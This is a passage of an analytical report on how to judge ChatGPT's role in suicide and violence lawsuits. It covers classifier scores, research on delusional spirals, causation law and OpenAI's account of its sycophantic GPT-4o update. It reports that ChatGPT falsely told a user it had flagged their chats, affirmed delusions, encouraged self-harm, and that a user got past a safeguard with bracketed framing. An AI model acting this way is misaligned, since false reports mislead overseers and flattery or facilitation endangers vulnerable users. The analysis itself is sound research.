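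If ChatGPT made exactly 100 referrals, each in response to a different flagged message, then 277 of the flagged messages (73%) received no referral. OpenAI could then truthfully say that ChatGPT had pointed Raine to help 100 times, even though his parents could also truthfully say that it had usually failed to do so when he wrote about harming himself. The number of flagged messages without a referral would be higher if some referrals answered messages that weren't flagged, or if two answered the same message.

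Even the 277 would not all be failures, because people write about one thing over several messages, and a good counsellor doesn't repeat a phone number after every sentence. If the 377 flagged messages fell into 100 separate exchanges, one referral in each would cover them all. But the referrals could equally have come mostly in the early months, with few of the 23 highest-scoring messages receiving one. The totals fit both cases, so only the order of the messages can show which is true.

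Order also matters within a single exchange. OpenAI can count the exchange with the square brackets as a referral and as an example of a user getting around a safeguard. The Raines can count it as a failure, since ChatGPT had already received months of messages about their son's state of mind. Both descriptions are accurate. The transcript can show how much he had disclosed before that night and how little it took to change ChatGPT's answer.

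The lawyers say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025, an escalation they call unmistakable. They also say his use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. If "a few dozen" means 40 and each chat is one message, about 1% of his messages were flagged at both the start and the end. These rough figures therefore do not show that a larger share of his messages concerned self-harm. The increase should still have concerned anyone watching, because 20 such messages a week from a teenager is alarming however much else he writes.

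The figures are also hard to reconcile with a steady rise. A steady climb from 2.5 flags a week to 20 over the roughly nineteen weeks from the start of December to 11 April would give about 210 flags, well short of 377, so some weeks probably had far more than 20. If the jump came just after 12 February, when OpenAI revised its published rules, it would fit the theory that the revision changed ChatGPT's behaviour. If it came in late March, when the lawyers say Raine's crisis became acute, it would fit a worsening condition at least as well as that theory. A full transcript gives the time of every message, so it could show when the jump came.

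### What a safety score means

A safety classifier's score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly a message resembles the examples of self-harm content in the classifier's training data. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the message is about self-harm only if engineers have checked that about nine in ten messages with that score are. Even then, the score does not measure the chance that the writer will come to harm.

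If the system acts on lower scores, it misses fewer people in danger but interrupts more people who are not. By the lawyers' figures, a 90% threshold would have triggered action on 23 of Raine's messages, and a 50% threshold on 181. The lawyers don't say what score a message needed to be flagged, but more than half of the 377 flagged messages scored 50% or less.

False alarms are a serious problem because real emergencies are such a small share of messages. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Raines' lawyers say OpenAI advertised its moderation service as detecting self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that self-harm messages were as rare as OpenAI's estimate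 for psychosis and mania, and that a classifier was right 99.8% of the time both for messages that involved self-harm and for those that didn't. Out of a million messages, 100 would be real cases, and the classifier would catch nearly all of them. It would also flag 0.2% of the other 999,900, or about 2,000 messages, so only about one flag in 21 would be real.

Raising the threshold might reduce the 2,000 false alarms to 200 but miss, say, 40 of the 100 real cases. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show this tradeoff. In the same example, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

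This arithmetic applies to single messages from strangers, so it doesn't excuse a company for ignoring repeated flags from one person. If Raine sent 10,000 messages and none concerned self-harm, the classifier in the example would flag about 20 by mistake. The lawyers report 377 flags. Mistakes can cluster, since a novelist writing about a suicide might set off hundreds of flags, but a count that high would still justify a closer look at the account. Raine's count suggests that existing software could have detected the risk even if most of the individual scores were too low to act on.

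A classifier can detect risk in a message without any employee learning of it, unless another part of the system sends the message to a reviewer. The lawyers allege that OpenAI could have flagged conversations for human review, and that its systems never stopped any conversation with Raine. Both allegations could be true even if nobody at OpenAI read what Raine wrote.

ChatGPT's own statements about flags are no better evidence. In May 2025 it persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian corporate recruiter, that he had discovered a new mathematical framework. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied Brooks's complete chats and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. A chat model can generate a sentence about an internal report whether or not the report exists, so an excerpt containing such a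 sentence doesn't prove that anyone was alerted.

A high score also doesn't show that the chat model "knew" anything. The classifier and the chat model are separate, and the chat model may never receive the score. The lawyers say that the last image Raine uploaded scored 0% for self-harm, but that after he sent two more messages, ChatGPT wrote that it knew what he was asking. If both are accurate, the classifier missed a danger that the chat model soon put into words, although by then Raine had told it more. No workable threshold would have flagged an image that scored 0%, so the fault lay with the classifier, or with a design that scored the image without the months of messages before it. The classifier worked for the 23 messages that scored above 90%, so an investigator would look for the fault in what the system did with those scores.

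The chat model's own text is therefore better evidence of whether it could recognise the danger. The lawyers say that on 10 March 2025 Raine asked ChatGPT whether it would consider him suicidal, and it answered that he was describing suicidal ideation. A model that can write this when asked has some ability to recognise the danger, which makes a capability limit a less likely cause and an alignment gap a more likely one. The exchange is weaker evidence about its replies when he had not asked so directly.

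### When the scores were made

The lawyers wrote that OpenAI's monitoring systems documented Raine's decline "in real-time" and scored every message and image, but they didn't say how they obtained the scores. They filed the complaint before discovery, so OpenAI had not yet had to hand over internal records. They did have the chats, and they attributed the 0% score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores text and images that outside developers submit. Anyone with the transcript could have run it through that service after Raine's death.

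The lawyers' wording is less definite in the complaint's next paragraph. They wrote that OpenAI's technology could analyse whole conversations, and that this analysis "would have revealed" warning signs if applied to Raine's. That wording describes an analysis that, as far as the lawyers knew, nobody had run. They made a stronger claim about the individual scores, but nothing in the complaint lets a reader confirm that OpenAI recorded them while Raine was alive.

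If OpenAI recorded the scores at the time, its system produced hundreds of warnings over several months and never ended a conversation. The causes of the failure would then include OpenAI's rule for responding to high scores, or the lack of such a rule. The records would also help the Raines argue that OpenAI had notice of the danger, although a court would still have to decide whether an automated score counts as a company's knowledge.

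If the lawyers computed the scores later, the scores would show that OpenAI had a tool that could pick out these messages, which supports the argument that a safer design was feasible. They would not show that the tool was running on Raine's account. OpenAI might have used another classifier inside ChatGPT, or updated the public one between April and August. An investigator would need OpenAI's logs to tell whether the messages went unflagged at the time or were flagged and ignored.

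Adler scored the Brooks chats afterwards, using classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released as open source, Futurism reported. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. It adds that it was unclear whether OpenAI was applying any such classifiers at the time. Adler scored the chatbot's replies, whereas the Raine flags concern the user's messages. Scores for replies are more direct evidence of chatbot failure, because a user in distress can send hundreds of alarming messages and get a good reply to each.

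### What researchers have learned from long logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of complete logs from people who report harm. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs grow while the chatbot affirms them. The study covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users, one of whom died by suicide.

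The researchers could not draw these users at random, so they advertised a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them and received other logs through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such people. Journalists referred some participants whose stories they had already investigated. The researchers then excluded logs without signs of delusion. Because of this selection, the study can't show how many users enter a delusional spiral, though it can describe what happens inside one.

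The 391,562 messages were too many to read closely, so the researchers defined 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They had a Gemini model score each message from 0 to 10 against each definition, with the three preceding messages for context. A message needed a score of seven to count as a match for most behaviours, and nine for those involving harm.

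To check the results, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. The model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Its score on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.566. The human raters scored 0.613 among themselves on a similar measure, so they also disagreed about many messages. For one behaviour, a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities, the model's agreement with people was only 0.08.

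Two of the researchers also read every message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones, so even with a strict threshold, 15% of the suicide flags and 38% of the violence flags were false alarms. They did not read all the unmarked messages, so nobody knows how many suicidal messages the model missed. The 377 flags in the Raine case may also include false alarms and leave out relevant messages, and no one has publicly checked them by hand.

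After the 69 confirmed messages, the chatbots acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. The percentages total more than 100 because a chatbot can do several of these things for the same user within a few messages, as the Raines' lawyers describe. A count of referrals therefore can't establish that a conversation was safe. The figures for violence are less certain because the paper gives two different numbers, 33.3% and 17%, for the share of cases in which chatbots encouraged it.

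Complete logs also let the researchers study the order of messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. When either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as many messages on average. Moore and colleagues caution that such messages might prolong a conversation or might result from deep involvement. The logs can't show which, because there is no second version of each conversation in which the chatbot declined to express romantic interest.

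Long logs can, however, be used in experiments. In *DelusionEval*, a follow-up project, researchers gave various models 589 conversation histories from 18 participants and examined how each model continued the conversations. Some delusion-linked behaviours were less common in larger and newer models, but the rates remained high. These results show how other models respond to the histories, but they cannot establish why the original model replied as it did.

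In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, the literary scholars Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) read chatbot dialogues closely, as a critic would read fiction. They argue that chatbots cast themselves and the user as characters in familiar stories, such as the misunderstood young person with one loyal friend, and affirm whatever the user contributes. They call this pattern "yes, and yes", in contrast to the "yes, and" rule that actors follow when improvising a scene, which leaves room for tension.

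Their method works best on a complete record. The journalist Kevin Roose published his entire two-hour conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, so Roine and colleagues can point to where its tone changed, and anyone can check their reading against the text. The chatbot began formally, became childlike and emotional after several questions about its feelings, and declared its love after Roose wrote that he trusted and liked it. It returned to businesslike prose when he asked for help buying a rake.

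The scholars cite complaints, including the Raines', as sources on the deaths. A pattern in a complaint's quotations may come from the chatbot or from the lawyers' selection. If the lawyers chose passages in which ChatGPT isolates a lonely boy from his family, a critic will find a story of isolation in them. The article also presents as fact one of the Raines' central allegations about ChatGPT's part in the death. The scholars don't examine how the models work technically, so their claim that the storytelling comes from training for engagement is a hypothesis that close reading cannot test. Their work helps describe how the replies may have felt to the person reading them, which bears more on the injury cause than on the failure cause.

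### What a full transcript leaves out

A full transcript would resolve much of the dispute over Raine's chats, including how many referrals ChatGPT made, when it made them and what it wrote next. Explaining why ChatGPT wrote those replies would also require the deployment record, because the same words could come from a different model version, system prompt or memory. Moore and colleagues had long logs from all 19 participants, but for nine of them they could not work out which model had produced the replies.

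The transcript may also be incomplete. A user can delete a conversation, and the company's retention rules determine whether a copy survives. People also use more than one account or chatbot, and Moore and colleagues warn that the logs people share often leave out part of their history. ChatGPT users can edit a message or ask for another answer, which creates branches that a copy of the visible conversation may omit. If the man in the composite case asked for three answers that night and his sister's screenshot shows only the third, the two missing replies could change the account of what went wrong. An investigator should therefore ask the vendor for every stored branch and a log of deletions, and compare them with the copy on the phone.

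A transcript also doesn't record the rest of a person's day. A six-hour gap between messages might mean sleep, school or an argument at home. OpenAI's lawyers say that in his last weeks Raine told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and been ignored. The chats can prove that he wrote this, but someone would have to ask the people he meant to find out whether it happened.

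## Whether the chatbot's replies caused the injury

The man in the composite case may never have read the chatbot's last reply, or may have read it without changing his mind. Or he may have been waiting for someone to object, and taken the chatbot's approval as permission. The reply was equally bad in all three scenarios, but it helped cause his death only if he took it as permission.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

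California's jury instruction on causation, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), requires a defendant's conduct to be a "substantial factor", which means a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed to the harm. The contribution must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. An optional sentence adds the but-for test, which excludes conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it.

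OpenAI made an argument of this kind after a shooting at Florida State University in 2025. A victim's family alleged that ChatGPT had helped and encouraged the accused gunman. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that people could find in public sources, according to *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, CNN, 2026). If a user would have found the same facts with a search engine, getting them from a chatbot may have made no difference. The argument is weaker for encouragement, such as telling a man that wanting peace for his family is generous, because a user wouldn't get that from a list of search results.

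More than one cause can be a substantial factor in an injury. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant can't escape responsibility just because another person, condition or event also contributed. Judges have to adapt that wording for product liability claims.

An earlier illness is therefore not a complete defence. In one case, a jury found that a San Diego hospital failed to diagnose Barbara Kastan's breast cancer in time in 2007, and that she died as a result in 2010. The hospital did not cause her cancer, but her family's expert thought she would probably have lived ten more years with a timely diagnosis. The hospital's owner appealed to the California Court of Appeal (2015), objecting to the expert's opinion and the jury instructions. The court approved the instruction on multiple causes and said that negligence need not be the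 only cause, in a passage quoted in California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer's *California Jury Instruction CACI 431 Causation*.

One weakness in the comparison with chatbots is the lack of data. Medical experts can consult survival rates for women whose doctors found the cancer early, but nobody has equivalent figures for suicidal people who received a good reply from a chatbot instead of a bad one.

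Defendants can also argue that suicide is a superseding cause, meaning a later event so independent of their conduct that the law no longer holds them responsible. Courts traditionally accepted this argument because they regarded suicide as a deliberate act. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that someone who intentionally causes serious mental distress can still be liable if the distress is a substantial factor in a suicide. If the defendant was only negligent, liability depended on whether the person who died could still understand and control the act.

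This gives plaintiffs another reason to allege intent. The lawsuits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October include claims of "deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide". But a company can design a chatbot to keep people talking without intending to distress them. How the older rules apply to chatbots is still unsettled.

Epidemiologists distinguish general causation, whether replies of this kind can cause suicide in anyone, from specific causation, whether they did so in one person. Public health bodies accept that words can affect suicide risk. *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), from the International Association for Suicide Prevention, lists responsible media reporting among the four main prevention measures of the World Health Organization (WHO). That makes general causation plausible for chatbots, but it doesn't show how large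 the effect is or who is susceptible.

California relaxes the proof of specific causation for asbestos. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025), a plaintiff can succeed by showing that exposure probably contributed to the person's *risk* of cancer. The instruction covers only asbestos, so a chatbot plaintiff can't rely on it. But a chat may contain more direct evidence of causation than an asbestos case can, because a person may write that a reply has changed his mind, while nobody can watch a fibre cause a tumour. If the man in the composite case had typed that he was about to ring his sister but now saw no need, his message would be strong evidence of specific causation, even without a population study.

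### What the Raine and Habib facts can support

OpenAI's main argument about the cause of Adam Raine's death, as Claims Journal reported it, rests on the suicidal thoughts he said he had for years before he used ChatGPT. If he did have them, ChatGPT did not start them, but that doesn't show he would have died in April 2025 without it.

Past self-harm and suicide attempts are the strongest predictors of suicide, but most people at high risk survive. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that only three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. By that estimate, Raine's history made him much more likely to die by suicide than another teenager, but his death was still improbable. The estimate isn't evidence that ChatGPT contributed to his death, because those three or four would die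 even without a chatbot.

To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how much the replies raised his risk. Suppose that 3.5 in every hundred people with a similar history die without harmful replies, and seven in every hundred die with them. Half of the seven deaths would be extra, so there would be an even chance that any one of them was due to the replies. If the figure with harmful replies were five instead of seven, the chance would be 30%. The general formula is

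probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

where RR, the relative risk, is the risk with the replies divided by the risk without them. It gives more than 50% only when the risk more than doubles, which is why some courts treat a doubling as a rough threshold for "more likely than not". The formula assumes that everyone in the group responds alike. It can also understate causation, because it leaves out deaths that would have happened later in any case but that the replies brought forward.

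If Raine told ChatGPT about his history, that also supports his parents' claim that the danger was foreseeable, because the chats showed he was vulnerable.

Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, told PolitiFact that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam Raine talked to before he died. That timing alone is weak evidence, because a teenager who used ChatGPT some 300 times a day, as the lawyers allege, would probably have talked to it last on any day. Messages showing that Raine hesitated, received an encouraging reply and then no longer hesitated would support his parents' case far better.

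The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died on 22 April 2026, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in October. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they say that he, by contrast, was a happy, healthy boy with no history of mental health problems. They say he had used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years, for homework and interests such as hiking routes and classic cars. In January he decided to read the Roman philosopher Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult.

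His parents allege that over the next three months ChatGPT steered him towards Nietzsche, nihilism and existentialism, and presented suicide in a harmful way. They say that on 30 March, 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and that it did not alert them or the authorities.

The family also relies on a police inquiry. Tech Justice Law says the police found no family or emotional cause for the death. The family says investigators from the Information Branch, a Lebanese police intelligence unit, identified sustained exposure to AI-generated philosophical ideas beyond Habib's understanding as a contributing factor, according to LBCI's *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته*. Both accounts of the inquiry come from the plaintiffs' side.

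If the police found no history of illness, OpenAI has one fewer rival explanation to offer. How much this helps the family depends on how thoroughly the police looked. Teenagers hide distress from their parents, and many people who die by suicide have no recorded diagnosis. Finding nothing would be stronger evidence if the police interviewed his friends and teachers and searched his other accounts than if they spoke only to his family.

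The reported finding about AI is harder to use as evidence of cause. Investigators who read dark conversations after a death will naturally link them to it, but they can't see the teenagers who had similar conversations and came to no harm. OpenAI's lawyers would want to know how the investigators reached their conclusion and whether anyone with psychiatric training took part.

Mathias's interest in philosophy is another possible explanation, since a boy who already felt hopeless might have looked for writers who seemed to share the feeling. His father rejects the idea that the conversations merely reflected his reading. Alsumaria's *دعوى قضائية.. عائلة لبنانية تتهم ChatGPT بالمساهمة في وفاة ابنها* reports that the father believes ChatGPT widened them by asking new questions and suggesting new lines of thought. A full transcript could test part of this by showing who first mentioned each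 writer. If Mathias asked about nihilism himself, Tech Justice Law's claim that ChatGPT led him there "unprompted" would be wrong. If ChatGPT raised it, the claim would stand, but that alone wouldn't show that the reading harmed him, since many teenagers read Nietzsche safely.

The Habibs claim that ChatGPT's replies made their son want to die. They also claim that its failure to warn them after 30 March deprived them of the chance to save him. The second claim could succeed even if something else caused his despair, because it depends on what his parents would have done with a warning and whether that would have saved him. Evidence about his mental health before January matters much more to the first claim.

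Plaintiffs sometimes say themselves that the user's mental health had declined before the chatbot was involved. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate says that his mental health spiralled during a divorce in 2018 and that he struggled with alcohol afterwards, according to Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*. It also says that the killings would not have happened without ChatGPT. Both claims can be true, because a man can live with an illness for seven years before something makes it dangerous. However, when the estate sued, its lawyers were still seeking the transcripts from the last days before the killings.

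### What a psychological autopsy can settle

Investigators could check many of these claims about a person's history with a psychological autopsy. Litman and his colleagues in Los Angeles developed the method in the 1950s to help a coroner decide whether unclear deaths were suicides. Interviewers ask relatives, friends, teachers and clinicians a structured set of questions. They combine the answers with medical, school and police records to build a timeline of the person's health, losses and statements.

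In the Raine case, investigators conducting such an inquiry could ask the people around Adam whether they knew of earlier suicidal thoughts, and whether he had asked them for help, as he told ChatGPT he had. In the Habib case, they could find out whether Mathias had confided in a friend or stopped sleeping. If several witnesses independently described a sudden change in February, their accounts would help to date the start of the crisis. Investigators could then see whether it began before or after the conversations changed.

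The method has well-known weaknesses. Bereaved people searching for an explanation may remember ordinary sadness as a warning sign. Interviewers also know the outcome, which can lead them to diagnose an illness that nobody would have diagnosed a month earlier. A lawsuit adds to these problems because the closest witnesses may be plaintiffs, and everyone involved may have read about the chatbot in the news.

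Chat logs can help with a psychological autopsy, because they record what the person wrote at the time. A team could assess the person's history from interviews and records before reading the chats, so that a shocking reply doesn't bias its view of that history. Even then, a psychological autopsy can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently. For that, researchers need to compare people who received different replies.

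### How many deaths to expect by chance

Counting known cases does not provide this comparison, because so many people use chatbots that some will die by suicide whatever the chatbots write. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, the latest year WHO's estimates cover. IASP gives the age-adjusted rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people.

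Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, that they would otherwise die by suicide at about the world rate, and that the chatbot has no effect on them. Rounding the rate to 9 gives

1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 deaths a year

or about 2,080 a week. The true figure could be quite different, because chatbot users are not a random sample of humanity. WHO's regional rates run from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, as Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) reports, and would give anything from 48,000 to 138,000 deaths. The rates themselves are uncertain too. Only 86 of the 183 countries in WHO's estimates have death records good enough to use directly.

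Gold counted at least ten lawsuits by May 2026 from families who say that people harmed themselves or others after using ChatGPT. In this example, a chatbot would cause about 1,080 extra deaths a year if it raised every user's risk by 1%, and prevent as many if it lowered the risk by 1%. Ten lawsuits are compatible with either effect. Worldwide suicide totals are too imprecise to show a difference of that size, since separate estimates for 2021 differ by nearly 20,000.

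The writer Andy Masley makes a similar argument about delusions. When a product's user base doubles within months, the number of users prone to delusions should double too, so reports will rise even if the product neither causes nor worsens delusions. He is right that many reports don't prove an effect, but his argument doesn't rule one out.

A flat suicide rate also doesn't rule out that a company's chatbot caused a particular death. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) describes ChatGPT as able both to harm and to help suicidal people. If ChatGPT prevented 5,000 of the 108,000 deaths and caused 5,000 others, the total would not change.

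In a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson, Sam Altman estimated that about 1,500 ChatGPT users die by suicide each week, Fortune (2025) reported. He assumed that 10% of the roughly 15,000 people who die by suicide worldwide each week used ChatGPT. The 10% was his figure for the share of the world's population that talks to ChatGPT, and nobody had measured its use among people who died by suicide. WHO's annual total works out at about 14,000 suicides a week, and ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users at the time, or about 8.5% of the world's population. Those figures give an estimate of about 1,200 a week.

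Altman's method would give the same answer whether ChatGPT were dangerous, harmless or life-saving, because it uses no information about what happened in any conversation. He qualified the number with "assuming this is right", according to a news story reposted by Awesome Capital (2025), and added that these people "probably talked about it". The Raines' *News Alert* presented this as something Altman "admitted". Madhyamam Online's *OpenAI considers alerting authorities over suicidal users* changed the meaning further by reporting that up to 1,500 users a week might be talking about suicide with ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's later figures, far more people than that do so, and most of them survive.

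He also told Carlson, "We probably didn't save their lives." He was admitting to missed chances to prevent deaths, not to causing them, but a lawsuit can rest on either, as the Habibs' claim about the missing warning shows.

### Why chatbot users may already be at higher risk

Suppose researchers found that heavy chatbot users die by suicide twice as often as other people. They would still have to account for confounding, where something else affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Distress is the obvious candidate, because it raises the risk of suicide and may also lead people to talk to a chatbot at night.

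Confounding can produce a large difference by itself. Suppose 10% of people are in serious distress and have a suicide rate of 54 per 100,000, while everyone else has a rate of 4. The overall rate is then 9. If distressed people make up 30% of heavy users, the heavy users' rate will be 19 (0.3 × 54 + 0.7 × 4). This is more than double the overall rate, so the difference would meet the rough legal threshold even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

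Real surveys have the same problem. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that those who used AI daily had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The AI may have made some of them depressed, or depression may have led them to use it. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. This supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

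The quality of the replies may be confounded too. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, 2026) reports on 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year described more harmful chatbot behaviour and more reliance on chatbots than the others did. Chatbots may treat suicidal users worse, but these users also raise dangerous subjects more often, which gives a chatbot more chances to fail. Either way, the people who receive the worst replies will tend to be those already at the highest risk.

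Collecting more reports of harm doesn't establish whether the chatbot's replies caused it. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from affected people and those close to them, many of whom described chatbots confirming delusional beliefs. Everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm, so the study can't show how often people receive similar replies and remain well.

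A user's distress and a chatbot's replies can also make each other worse. A sad person might talk to a chatbot more, receive worse replies and become sadder. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk builds over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. The *News Alert* says the share of Raine's chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 17% in April, while his daily use also grew steeply. Either increase could have driven the other. Researchers can't simply adjust for a user's distress in March, because February's replies may have caused some of it and the adjustment would hide that effect. Statistical methods exist for this problem, but they need dated measurements of both the distress and the replies.

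### Studies that could separate cause from coincidence

A case-control study starts with people who died and compares them with similar people who did not. Researchers would take the deaths from official registers, match each person who died with several living users of the same age, sex and medical history, and link both groups to their chat logs. To reduce confounding, they could include only people who had mentioned suicide to a chatbot.

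Suppose that 60 of 200 people who died had received a harmful reply in their last month, compared with 120 of 800 living users over the same period. The odds of a harmful reply would be 60 to 140 among those who died and 120 to 680 among the living users, an odds ratio of about 2.4. For rare outcomes such as suicide, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so by the earlier formula, the probability of causation would be about 59%. That holds only if the matching has made the groups equally ill to begin with. Researchers could also compare each person's last week with one of their earlier weeks. This would remove the effect of lasting traits, such as a family history, but not of a sudden crisis.

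Changes to the model can also help show whether a chatbot's replies caused harm, because users don't choose when a company makes them. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) studied posts on a Reddit forum and found that those about emotional engagement, such as using ChatGPT for mental health support, began to rise in May 2024, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o. The timing suggests that the release may have contributed to the rise, but OpenAI had also published its first Model Spec five days before the release, and the study measured what people posted rather than whether they came to harm.

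If a company introduced a new model to some regions a few months before others, researchers could compare the change in each region over the same period. This design, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affects all the regions equally, such as the season or a widely reported death. It would be most useful when the replies change a lot. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used OpenAI's figures to estimate that the share of undesired replies in relevant conversations fell from about 60% before August 2025 to 8% by the end of the year. The estimate depends on simplifying assumptions and on OpenAI having measured its replies consistently. If bad replies were causing many deaths, a fall that large should have reduced deaths among ChatGPT users compared with similar non-users.

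*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applied difference-in-differences to social media posts by people who had started using companion chatbots. The results depended heavily on the comparison group. Expressions of depression were 15% higher among companion users than in a control group that didn't use AI, but only 3% higher than in a group of language-model users. There was no significant difference from a third group. The smaller gap with language-model users suggests that much of the 15% difference may reflect who takes up AI. None of these studies used suicide deaths as an outcome.

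A randomised trial would deal with confounding best. A company could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users, and to the other half some months later. Because the halves would be chosen by chance, they should be equally distressed at the start. It would be unethical to give anyone a reply that researchers believed to be dangerous, but a company could compare two approaches that clinicians consider reasonable, such as referring the user immediately and asking a few questions first.

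The trial would have to be very large. At a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction would need to follow about 17 million people in each group for a year. If it enrolled only people with ten times the usual risk, it would need about 1.7 million in each group. Researchers would need fewer people if they counted suicide attempts or emergency visits, which are more common than deaths. A company with a billion users has enough for any of these trials, but it doesn't normally learn which users have died.

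## Company blog posts, press statements and published statistics

OpenAI measures how ChatGPT answers suicidal users and has published some of the results. It has also explained one bad update in detail, conceded a weakness in its safeguards and announced many fixes. Outsiders can't check most of this, so how far to rely on a statement depends partly on the kind of claim it makes.

An admission against interest, meaning a statement that hurts the company making it, is usually credible because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. But it is often too general to explain a particular conversation. A causal explanation links a failure to a decision, such as a change in training, and its reliability depends on the tests behind it. An announced fix shows what the company decided to do next. A published statistic depends on what the company chose to count. OpenAI often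 puts all four in one post, and the explanation can be wrong even when the admission is credible.

Press statements about lawsuits tend to be less informative. When lawyers filed seven suits in November 2025, OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to The San Francisco Standard's *‘The only redemption there is’* (2025). It gave almost the same reply in December to the lawsuit over Suzanne Adams's death. Associated Press' *Open AI, Microsoft Face Lawsuit over ChatGPT’s Alleged Role in Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025) noted that OpenAI also listed recent safety improvements but did not address the merits of the allegations. Because OpenAI responded to a suicide and a killing in nearly the same way, its replies don't help readers determine what caused either.

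### Two accounts of the flattering update

OpenAI's most detailed causal explanation concerns the GPT-4o update that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. In a short first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison called that account "relatively thin". On 2 May OpenAI published a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

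The longer post describes the last stage of training, in which the model writes replies, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores are based on several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believed that the ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users can favour agreeable replies.

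An invented example shows why the balance between signals matters. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each signal, so outsiders can see that its explanation is plausible but can't check it.

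OpenAI was more definite about its review process. The update's results on standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. It released the update anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". The admission is specific because OpenAI identified the decision, the reasons for it and the warning it overrode.

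People outside OpenAI could confirm the excess flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and received encouragement from ChatGPT instead of concern. Withdrawing the update also gave OpenAI a rough experiment. If the flattery stopped when the company restored the previous version, the update had caused it. But OpenAI removed all the changes at once, so the result can't show which one was responsible. Engineers could find out by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time. OpenAI reported no such test and called its account an "early assessment".

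OpenAI also changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery until it could replace the model. If that worked, the same model behaved better with different instructions, which would make at least part of the fault an alignment gap. OpenAI published no measurements of the effect. The change also means two users could have talked to the same model that weekend under different instructions, so an investigator would need to know the time of each conversation as well as the model's name.

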